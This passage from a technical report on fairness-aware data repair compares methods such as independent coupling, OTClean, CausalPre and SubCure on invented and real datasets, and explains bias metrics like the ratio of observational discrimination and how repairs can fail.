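Independent coupling also has the best fairness guarantee for people outside the training table. Salimi and colleagues prove that a model's fairness carries over to new people if, among those with the same admissible values, the mix of gender and inadmissible attributes matches that in the repaired table. Independent coupling does not change that mix, so the condition holds when the new people come from the same population. Factorization and MaxSAT meet it only approximately. Independent coupling is also the fastest, taking 12 seconds on Adult, compared with 20 for factorization and 30 to 40 for MaxSAT.

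All three methods have trouble with small groups. If age, education, occupation and weekly hours are admissible, there are far more possible combinations than people in Adult, and many people are the only one with their combination. In a group of one, the label can't depend on gender, so the repair has nothing to change. A regression trained on the repaired data still compares people across groups, so it can learn that husbands have higher incomes than single women of similar age and education. Analysts therefore sort ages and hours into broad bands first. Broader bands make the repair more effective, but it then treats people as alike even if they differ in ways the user considers legitimate.

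### Editing marital status with optimal transport

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving material from one arrangement to another at the lowest cost. Pirhadi, Moslemi and colleagues (2024), in *OTCLEAN*, apply it to records. The user chooses a cost c(v, v′) for changing a record v into v′, and the software looks for a plan π, where π(v, v′) is the share of all records that it changes from v to v′. It minimises

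Σ c(v, v′) × π(v, v′)

on two conditions. The plan has to start from the actual frequencies in the table, and the frequencies it produces have to satisfy the chosen independence rule.

The plan involves chance because identical records sometimes need to be treated differently. Consider a table with four records: (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and two copies of (1, 1, 0). Suppose the last two attributes have to be independent. Changing one copy of (1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1) is enough, but a fixed rule would change both. OTClean instead gives each copy a 50% chance of changing, so in a large table about half of them will change.

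Solving the problem exactly is impractical for large tables, because the independence rule multiplies unknown quantities together. The faster version of OTClean alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the target frequencies fixed and find a cheap plan that reaches them. The software does this with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of a matrix until their totals are right. An extra term in the objective rewards plans that spread the changes out, which speeds up the calculation.
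2. Hold the plan fixed and adjust the target frequencies until they satisfy the independence rule, using the same rank-one factorization as Capuchin.

Pirhadi and colleagues prove that the process converges, though it may not reach the repair that changes the data least. On Adult it took about 20 minutes, compared with 66 seconds for either of Capuchin's two factorization methods in the same experiments. The running time depends mainly on the number of possible combinations of attribute values, and hardly at all on the number of people.

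For fairness, Pirhadi and colleagues use a different rule from Capuchin's:

S ⊥ I | A

The repair requires gender to be independent of the inadmissible attributes among people with the same admissible values. This requirement does not involve the label. The repair's cost function allows only inadmissible values to change. On the Adult dataset, this means that marital status changes, while gender, the admissible attributes and income stay the same.

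In the invented table, 60% of men and 16% of women are married, or 38% of everybody. To give both sexes the overall rate, the repair relabels 220 married men as unmarried and 220 unmarried women as married. Any common rate between 16% and 60% would also take 440 edits, so the number of edits alone doesn't determine the result, but keeping the overall rate is a natural choice. If the repair picks the 440 people at random within their groups, the table becomes:

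| Group after the repair | People | High income | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married men | 380 | 171 | 45.0% |
| Unmarried men | 620 | 119 | 19.2% |
| Married women | 380 | 83 | 21.8% |
| Unmarried women | 620 | 31 | 5.0% |
| **All married** | **760** | **254** | **33.4%** |
| **All unmarried** | **1,240** | **150** | **12.1%** |

Nobody's income has changed, so the labels still show the 17.6-point gap. What has changed is that marital status no longer reveals gender.

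Suppose a lender trains a model on the repaired table without the gender column. The model estimates a 33.4% chance of a high income for married people and 12.1% for unmarried people. In the repaired table, these estimates average 20.2% for each sex. But real applicants have their original marital status, so their estimates average 24.9% for men and 15.5% for women, a gap of 9.4 points. If the lender approves everyone with at least a 30% chance, it approves 60% of the men and 16% of the women, the same shares as a lender using the original data with a 40% cut-off.

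To avoid this, the lender would have to repair applicants' records too. It would need to know each applicant's gender, then treat a random 37% of married men as unmarried and a random 26% of unmarried women as married. I doubt many lenders would want to explain this practice to customers.

A model that uses gender as an input does worse. It learns the four separate rates in the table, and its estimates for the repaired records reproduce the full 17.6-point gap. For real applicants the gap grows to 27.0 points, with average estimates of 34.7% for men and 7.7% for women. Its estimates are too high for unmarried men because 220 of the men labelled unmarried in the training data were married, and too low for married women because most of the women labelled married were single. Anyone who uses this repair should therefore leave gender out of the model and apply the same repair to new records.

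These problems come from the choice of rule, not from optimal transport, because OTClean can enforce any conditional independence, including Capuchin's rule about the label.

Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, also change attributes and leave the label unchanged. They use race as the sensitive attribute in Adult and divide people by whether they have a college education. Within each education level, they match people from the two racial groups so that the total difference between matched people's attributes is as small as possible, then move each person's attributes halfway towards those of their matches. If one group of graduates averaged 36 hours of work a week and the other 42, with the same spread, both would end up averaging 39. They learn these adjustments from a small sample and apply them to a much larger archive, because a new optimisation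 for every batch of records would take too much computation. To do this, they need to know or estimate the race of everyone in the archive.

Langbridge and colleagues deliberately do not correct for the fact that more white people have a college education, which they regard as society's unfairness and outside the scope of a data repair. In this report's terms, they treat education as admissible and every variable they adjust, including hours, as inadmissible. That is a much stricter list than the one Salimi and colleagues used for the same dataset.

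### Choosing columns without changing records

The simplest alternative is to train the model only on the admissible columns. This also satisfies the condition for justifiable fairness, without altering any records. In the invented table, it leaves no columns to train on, so the model gives everyone a 20.2% chance of a high income.

Independent coupling gave everyone the same 20.2% because, after that repair, the share of high incomes among people with given admissible values doesn't depend on gender or marital status and equals the share in the original data. A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would therefore make the same predictions from the repaired table as from the admissible columns of the original. If a repaired table gives more accurate predictions than dropping the columns, the most likely reason is that the repair left some of the forbidden connection in place. Salimi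 and colleagues give this explanation for their own results on Adult, where they enforced the rule only approximately.

For someone training a single model, dropping columns achieves nearly as much as an exact repair, with less effort and no invented data. Repair is more useful to an organisation that must release a whole table to others, who may train models on any of its columns. It is also useful to someone who wants to give up a little fairness for accuracy and control how much.

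Dropping every column that isn't admissible can discard harmless information. In *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) start from the sensitive and admissible attributes and use conditional independence tests to find which other columns are safe to add, so the user doesn't have to classify them. Their algorithm, SeqSel, keeps a column if it carries no information about the sensitive attribute. It then tests the remaining columns against the outcome to find those that are safe even though they carry such information.

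In the invented table, marital status would fail on both counts because it is related to gender and predicts income. A column for region would pass if men and women were spread across regions in the same way. The model could then use regional differences in income, whereas an exact Capuchin repair with region listed as inadmissible would prevent it from using them.

SeqSel needs more tests as the number of columns grows, and with thousands of tests, some will give the wrong answer by chance. A second algorithm, GrpSel, tests columns in groups. If a group is independent of gender, GrpSel accepts all its columns after a single test. Otherwise, it splits the group and tests the parts. When there are few proxies, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of columns.

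The approach assumes faithfulness, which in theory rules out cases where two columns each pass the test alone but together reveal everyone's gender. For example, two yes-or-no columns could each be split evenly among men and among women, but always agree for men and always disagree for women. Small samples are a bigger worry in practice, because a test with too little data to detect a proxy will let it through, and the analyst will see no sign of the error.

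### Repair methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work tries to make repairs practical for tables with many columns and to keep more of the useful information. In *CausalPre*, Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025) object that methods built only to satisfy an independence rule can produce implausible records. They imagine hiring data for manual jobs where employers prefer men regardless of strength. A repair could satisfy the rule by making every woman in the table weak and every man strong. Gender would then add no information beyond strength, but the table would be absurd.

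CausalPre avoids this by aiming for the frequencies

P′ = P(all columns except the label) × P(Y | A, W)

where W stands for additional attributes that have nothing to do with the sensitive one. The relations among all the other columns stay as they were, and the method redraws only the label. If there are no additional attributes, this is the same formula as independent coupling, and on the invented table it gives the same 20.2%. The objection about weak women and strong men therefore applies to MaxSAT and to general matrix factorization, but independent coupling already preserved the mix of gender and strength.

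The new part of CausalPre is how it estimates these frequencies. A table with 20 columns of ten values each has 10²⁰ possible records, far too many to count one by one. The software puts strongly related columns together in small overlapping groups, counts the combinations within each group, and multiplies the results. With six columns, for example, it might use

P(V₁, …, V₆) ≈ P(V₁, V₂) × P(V₃, V₄ | V₁) × P(V₅, V₆ | V₄)

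Choosing the best groups is again NP-hard, so CausalPre builds them step by step from the pairs of columns with the most mutual information. This can lose weaker relations between columns in different groups.

The newest method, from the same researchers, deals with columns whose role is unclear. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) gives the example of a lender that uses postcodes. A postcode can reveal race, but it can also show that an applicant lives in a town whose only large factory is about to close. If the lender treats postcode as inadmissible, an ordinary repair also discards the information about the factory.

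Their software, LatentPre, adds a latent attribute, one that the table doesn't record. In the postcode example, it represents the local economy. The method assumes that this attribute is independent of race and influences both postcode and the risk of default. It estimates the attribute with expectation-maximization, which alternates between guessing each person's latent value and updating the frequencies from those guesses. The repair keeps the latent attribute's influence on default but removes the direct influence of postcode.

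A hidden attribute can be invented to fit almost any data, so the researchers restrict where it may appear in the causal graph. With those restrictions, the recorded data determine the frequencies of its values in nearly all cases, though not which value gets which name. But the data can't show that the hidden attribute is legitimate. The researchers assume it is independent of race or gender, and "local economy" is only the analyst's name for it.

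The joint incomes in Adult show how this could go wrong. If an analyst treated marital status as ambiguous and used LatentPre to recover the legitimate signal behind it, the hidden attribute could easily be joint tax filing, and the analyst might mistake it for "stability".

### What a repaired record describes

Salimi and colleagues describe a repaired table as a sample from a "hypothetical fair world". Any record the repair inserts describes no real person, and any record it edits may give a real person an income or marital status they never had. If the file still has names or staff numbers, it now contains false statements about identifiable people, so an organisation should remove those identifiers before sharing it.

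The hypothetical world isn't a forecast either. Independent coupling keeps the number of high incomes in the invented table at 404, so women gain 88 of them only because men lose 88. An employer who stopped underpaying women could raise their pay without cutting anyone else's. The coupled table also retains the original marriage rates, although a fairer labour market might well change who marries.

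A repaired table is unsuitable for measuring a pay gap, estimating the effect of marriage or defending an employer in court. The gap in the coupled table is zero because the formula set it to zero. A repair also treats the original columns as accurate, so it can't restore the wives missing from Adult or separate one spouse's income from the other's.

An analyst who repairs a table should keep the original, mark the new file as altered, and record the method and the list of admissible attributes. Any filtering of records should come before the repair, because the independence the repair creates holds for the whole table but may fail in a subset. If someone later keeps only full-time workers, for example, the connection between gender and income could return.

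## Checking the repaired data and the model trained on it

A table repaired to satisfy an independence rule will pass a test of that rule, so the test reveals almost nothing. A useful check examines the trained model's predictions for real people with unaltered records. In the invented data, a model can treat men and women alike on repaired records and still give men nearly eight times women's odds of approval on applicants' unaltered records.

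### The ratio of observational discrimination

Salimi and colleagues measure bias in predictions with the ratio of observational discrimination, or ROD. It divides men's odds of a favourable prediction by women's odds, among people with the same admissible attributes. Odds are the number of favourable predictions divided by the number of unfavourable ones. For people with admissible values a, and with O = 1 for a prediction of high income,

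ROD(a) = [P(O = 1 | man, a) × P(O = 0 | woman, a)] / [P(O = 0 | man, a) × P(O = 1 | woman, a)]

A value of 1 means men and women have equal odds. Above 1, the odds favour men, and below 1, they favour women. The formula needs only the model's predictions, not a causal graph or access to the model's workings.

The second invented table has 600 men and 380 women who work long hours, and 400 men and 620 women who don't. Suppose weekly hours are the only admissible attribute and a model makes these predictions:

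| | Men predicted high | Women predicted high | ROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long hours | 300 of 600 | 152 of 380 | 1.5 |
| Shorter hours | 40 of 400 | 62 of 620 | 1.0 |

Among people with long hours, men's odds are 300/300 = 1 and women's are 152/228 = 0.67, so the ratio is 1.5.

The overall ROD depends on how the analyst combines the groups. A plain average here is 1.25, while a standard pooled estimate, which accounts for group sizes, is 1.34. Pirhadi and colleagues use the logarithm of a plain average, so 0 means no bias. Salimi and colleagues use a pooled estimate rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but their paper gives 0 as the fair value in one place and 1 in another. ROD figures from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

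Comparing the ROD of a model's predictions with the ROD of the actual outcomes shows whether the model has increased an existing difference. Salimi and colleagues did this for COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending. They compared white and Black defendants with the same number of prior convictions and equally serious charges. For actual reoffending, the 95% confidence interval for the ROD was 0.7 to 0.9, meaning slightly lower odds for white defendants. For the program's scores, it was 0.3 to 0.5. COMPAS therefore exaggerated the difference in odds by a factor of about two.

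### A ratio of 1 with a large raw gap

ROD does not measure differences that come from the admissible attributes. The invented chain of shops promoted 30 of its 100 men to manager and only 10 of 100 equally qualified women. If a lender approves 90% of managers and 20% of cashiers, regardless of sex, it approves 41 of the men and 27 of the women. With occupation as an admissible attribute, the ROD is 1 in both jobs, although the whole 14-point gap comes from biased promotion.

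A model with no predictive value can also have an ROD of 1. For example, a lender who approved people by tossing a coin would give men and women equal odds in every group. Analysts therefore need to report the raw gap and a measure of predictive performance alongside the ROD.

### Capuchin's results on Adult

Salimi and colleagues tested Capuchin with the list they had chosen for Adult, in which only marital status is inadmissible. They split the data into five parts, repaired four, trained a model on those, and tested it on the unrepaired fifth, rotating until each part had been the test set (five-fold cross-validation). The three models were a regression, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and a small neural network, the most accurate of ten other methods on the original data.

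Every repair method reduced the ROD for every model. In the best-known result, soft MaxSAT, which enforces only a small fraction of the logical conditions, removed almost half of the measured bias and lowered accuracy by only 1%.

"Half" depends on the scale, and the paper doesn't explain how it rescales the ratio. Starting from an ROD of 3, halving the distance to 1 gives 2, but halving the logarithm gives 1.73. The loss of accuracy is also larger than it sounds. Predicting a low income for everybody in Adult is right about 76% of the time, and an ordinary model reaches about 85%, so one percentage point is roughly a ninth of the model's improvement.

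Accuracy also measures agreement with Adult's original labels, so a partial repair that leaves some of marital status's influence gains accuracy by reproducing the joint-income flaw in those labels.

Dropping the gender and marital status columns reduced bias about as much as the repairs did, but the repaired data gave much higher accuracy. That advantage probably comes from enforcing the rule only approximately, so a fairer comparison would measure each method's accuracy at the same level of remaining bias.

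Some bias remained after the repairs, and it generally favoured women, whereas the original bias favoured men. Salimi and colleagues expected some remaining bias because a trained model only approximates the data and because they left the test records unrepaired, but neither reason explains why it favoured women. In most cases the remaining bias was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show it was negligible. As with the faculty salaries, an equivalence test would be more informative, for instance to check whether the data rule out an ROD below 0.9 or above 1.1.

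A repair can improve one measure of fairness and worsen another. Salimi and colleagues compared Capuchin with two older methods, one by Feldman and colleagues and one by Calmon and colleagues, that aim to equalise groups' overall rates of favourable predictions. On COMPAS data, both older methods brought these rates closer together but increased the ROD, so defendants with similar records received less equal treatment. The analyst should therefore choose the main measure before seeing the results.

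In *Through the Data Management Lens*, Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2021) retested Capuchin as one of 13 approaches to fair prediction. The test isn't fully independent, because Salimi is one of the researchers. The methods based on causal reasoning, including Capuchin, consistently reduced the total effect of the sensitive attribute on predictions in all three datasets, while other methods were unpredictable and often made direct effects worse. But the researchers left out soft MaxSAT because they found no instructions for choosing how much to repair, so they didn't check the result in which half the bias was removed with a 1% loss.

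Islam and colleagues also combined each repair method with five kinds of model on Adult. They found that the balance between accuracy and fairness varied noticeably with the kind of model, and they recommend tuning each model's settings on the repaired data. An organisation that repairs a table once and gives it to several teams can't assume that a check of one team's model applies to the others.

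### OTClean against Capuchin

Pirhadi and colleagues tested OTClean on Adult, again with marital status as the inadmissible attribute. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC suits Adult better than accuracy does because a model that predicts a low income for everyone scores no better than guessing.

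The researchers tried two ways of measuring the size of a change to a record. One used the ordinary distance between the old and new values, after putting all attributes on a common scale. The other used a distance learned from the data, which gave more weight to differences that matter for predicting the outcome.

On both Adult and COMPAS, OTClean's models were at least as fair as those from Capuchin or from dropping columns, and had a higher AUC. The paper shows these scores only in charts. OTClean took 20 minutes, far longer than Capuchin's factorization methods, though Capuchin's MaxSAT method also took about 12 minutes. These running times are acceptable if an organisation repairs its data once, but inconvenient if it has to repeat the repair with many different lists of admissible attributes.

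The comparison may favour OTClean. Pirhadi and colleagues write that they used it "to preprocess the dataset", which could include the test records, while Salimi and colleagues designed Capuchin to repair only the training data. If OTClean's models made predictions from cleaned records and Capuchin's from original ones, that difference would explain part of OTClean's advantage in fairness.

On one of the two datasets, the model trained on data repaired with Capuchin's MaxSAT method had an AUC of exactly 0.5 in every round of cross-validation. The repair had apparently destroyed all the useful information. Such a model can't discriminate against any group, so reporting only its ROD would make it look successful.

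### When fairness carries over to new people

A model trained on a repaired table has learned from a population that doesn't exist. Salimi and colleagues' guarantee that its fairness carries over to new people requires their mix of gender and inadmissible attributes to match the repaired table's, at each set of admissible values a:

P_new(s, i | a) = P_repaired(s, i | a)

Independent coupling keeps the original mix, and the other methods only approximate it. In the first invented table, where no attribute is admissible, the differences are easy to see:

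| Share of the table | Original and independent coupling | Matrix factorization | MaxSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married men | 30.0% | 22.5% | 20.7% |
| Unmarried men | 20.0% | 23.1% | 23.8% |
| Married women | 8.0% | 6.0% | 5.5% |
| Unmarried women | 42.0% | 48.4% | 50.0% |
| **People with high incomes** | **20.2%** | **14.0%** | **5.0%** |

A model that had learned the repaired frequencies perfectly would not need this condition here, because it would give everyone the same estimate, however many of the new applicants were married men. Real models are less exact, and they fit worst where the repaired table has few records. A repair that deletes records may even remove every married woman in some occupation, and the model's estimate for the next such applicant is then based entirely on records of other people.

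The last row of the table suggests comparing the share of all applicants, regardless of gender, whom the model predicts to have high incomes with the share who actually do. If the model predicted 5% and 20% of recent applicants turn out to have high incomes, the repair has changed the overall level of the predictions as well as removing the bias.

Despite its guarantee, independent coupling wasn't the best method in practice. On Adult, Salimi and colleagues found that factorization and MaxSAT balanced accuracy and fairness better than independent coupling did. On COMPAS, where more people share the same admissible values, factorization and independent coupling did better than MaxSAT.

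Leaving new records unrepaired does much more harm with the rule that Pirhadi and colleagues enforce. The lender who trained a model on their repair of the invented table, with a 30% cut-off, approves exactly the married people. In the repaired records men and women are equally likely to be married, so the ROD is 1. Among real applicants, 60% of the men and 16% of the women are married, and it is

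(0.60 × 0.84) / (0.40 × 0.16) = 7.9

The lender would find no bias if it tested the model on repaired records, but a very large bias if it tested the model on last month's applications. Ding and colleagues' state-by-state results suggest that the lender would need to repeat the check when its applicants change, even if it chose a better rule.

### How few records a result depends on

Searching for a small change to a table can also test how reliable a causal estimate is. *Stress-Testing Causal Claims via Cardinality Repairs* (Gabbay, Guan and colleagues, 2025) presents SubCure, a program that looks for the fewest records whose removal would move an estimated effect into a range the user chooses. If removing a handful of records is enough, the analyst should examine them before relying on the estimate.

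The user names a treatment (the supposed cause), an outcome and the confounders to hold fixed. SubCure usually estimates the effect by linear regression and gives each record t an influence score:

influence(t) = effect in the whole table − effect without record t

SubCure then removes influential records one at a time until the effect reaches the target range, updating the scores as it goes. To save time, it groups similar records and scores only a sample from each group. Finding the smallest set of records to remove is NP-complete, so the number SubCure removes is only an upper limit on the number needed.

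The largest example uses data on 1,188,308 people from the American Community Survey. Gabbay and colleagues estimate that having no disability raises annual wages by $8,774, holding education, health insurance, gender and age fixed. Removing 8,400 records, or 0.7% of the data, raises the estimate to $11,512. Many of the people in those records worked in low-wage service jobs with high rates of disability.

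SubCure can also remove whole subgroups, such as everyone with a certain combination of age and insurance. Raising the estimate by a similar amount then requires removing 11.9% of the data, and lowering it requires removing 74%. Gabbay and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the wage effect is fairly stable in the downward direction, but this holds only for the removal of whole subgroups. When SubCure selects individual records instead, removing 7,200 of them (0.6%) is enough to lower the estimate by a comparable amount.

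Another weakness of the wage estimate, which SubCure can't detect, is that it holds employer-provided insurance fixed. If a disability keeps someone out of a job that provides insurance, this hides part of the disability's effect on wages, just as holding rank fixed can hide biased promotion. SubCure accepts whatever list of confounders the user supplies, and its developers say errors in that list are a major source of bias.

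Their salary example uses 47,702 responses to a Stack Overflow survey of software developers. Higher education appears to raise annual salary by $13,236, with continent, gender and ethnicity held fixed. Removing 67 people (0.14%) reduces this to $8,269. If half of the respondents had higher education, and we ignore the controls, those 67 would have to report salaries nearly $1.8 million above their group's average, on average. Some of them may have entered a monthly salary as a weekly one. An analyst who finds this should check the entries and repeat the estimate with medians or with logarithms of salary.

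Applying SubCure to a gender effect is straightforward, although none of the four real datasets in the study has gender as the treatment. The treatment is being a man, the outcome is salary, and the target is a gap too small to matter. An invented firm has 100 men and 100 women. Five male executives earn $260,000 and everyone else earns $60,000, so men average $70,000 and the gap is $10,000. Removing one executive from the data lowers the men's average by $1,919, while removing any other man raises it by $101. SubCure would therefore remove the five executives, 2.5% of the staff, and the gap would vanish. In a second firm, every man earns $70,000 and every woman $60,000, so the gap stays at $10,000 no matter whom SubCure removes, as long as at least one man and one woman are left.

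The first firm's gap is real, though fragile in SubCure's sense. It comes from the five records, and the next question is why no woman is an executive. An employer who deleted those records as "influential outliers" and then reported equal pay would be hiding the main finding. SubCure is useful for finding records to investigate, but the analyst should delete a record only after showing that it is wrong.

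Small datasets nearly always look fragile. The Salaries dataset has only 39 women, so removing one who earned $40,000 less than the women's average would narrow the raw gap by about $1,050. An analyst should also run the search in both directions, towards zero and towards a larger gap, since testing only one makes a claim look weaker or stronger than the data justify.

SubCure looks for the records whose removal would change the result most, so even if removing a small percentage overturns the result, random mistakes in the same number of records might not. In a German credit dataset, removing 42 of 1,000 people eliminated the estimated effect of owning a house on credit risk. An older method estimated that hidden bias would have to replace more than 50% of the data to cancel the same effect.

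### Signs of a failed repair

A raw gap that appears or grows after a repair suggests a wrong causal graph. Salimi and colleagues' second imaginary college, for example, admits half of each sex, purely on qualifications that the table doesn't record. If an analyst treats department as admissible and applies independent coupling, every applicant to department A gets an 83.3% chance of admission and every applicant to B gets a 35.7% chance. Since most men apply to B, the repair lowers the men's overall rate to 40.5% and raises the women's to 59.5%, creating a 19-point gap in data from a fair process.

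When groups contain very few people (sparse cells), the repair changes almost nothing. The ROD is also undefined for a group with no women or no men. The analyst should count how many people belong to groups that contain both sexes, then recompute the ROD with broader bands of age and hours. A large jump in the ROD suggests that the original groups were too small to reveal the bias.

Neither the ROD nor the accuracy on held-out records can reveal a mislabelled outcome, because the test labels have the same fault as the training labels. In Adult, the income recorded for married people is the couple's income. A repair equalises that figure, and every statistic computed from the file will look normal. Detecting the fault requires evidence from outside the file, such as payslips for a few hundred of the people in it.

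Errors that affect one group more than another are especially harmful. Islam and colleagues corrupted COMPAS training data for half of the African American defendants and a tenth of the others by swapping, distorting or deleting values. Most methods that repair the data or change the training lost 5 to 10% in accuracy. Methods that adjust a finished model's predictions were less affected, but they also performed worse when software had filled in missing values for race and the outcome.

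If an admissible attribute is itself biased, the ROD will be close to 1 while a raw gap remains, and it will rise once the analyst removes that attribute from the list. For the lender and the chain of shops, the ROD is 1 with occupation admissible and 1.9 without it. This comparison shows how much the result depends on the list, but not which list is right. The chain's promotion records would be better evidence on that question than any further analysis of the lender's predictions. Islam and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their own results on Adult, where most of gender's effect passes through attributes such as education and occupation, and note that this pattern may itself be a bias worth removing.

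An analyst who reuses a table to measure a pay gap can tell that it has been repaired if the groups' shares of high incomes match too closely. After independent coupling, all four groups in the invented table have the same 20.2% share. In a real sample with only 160 married women, chance alone would typically move their share about three points away from the true rate. Shares that match to a decimal place across four groups almost certainly come from a formula, so the analyst has to measure the gap in the original file.
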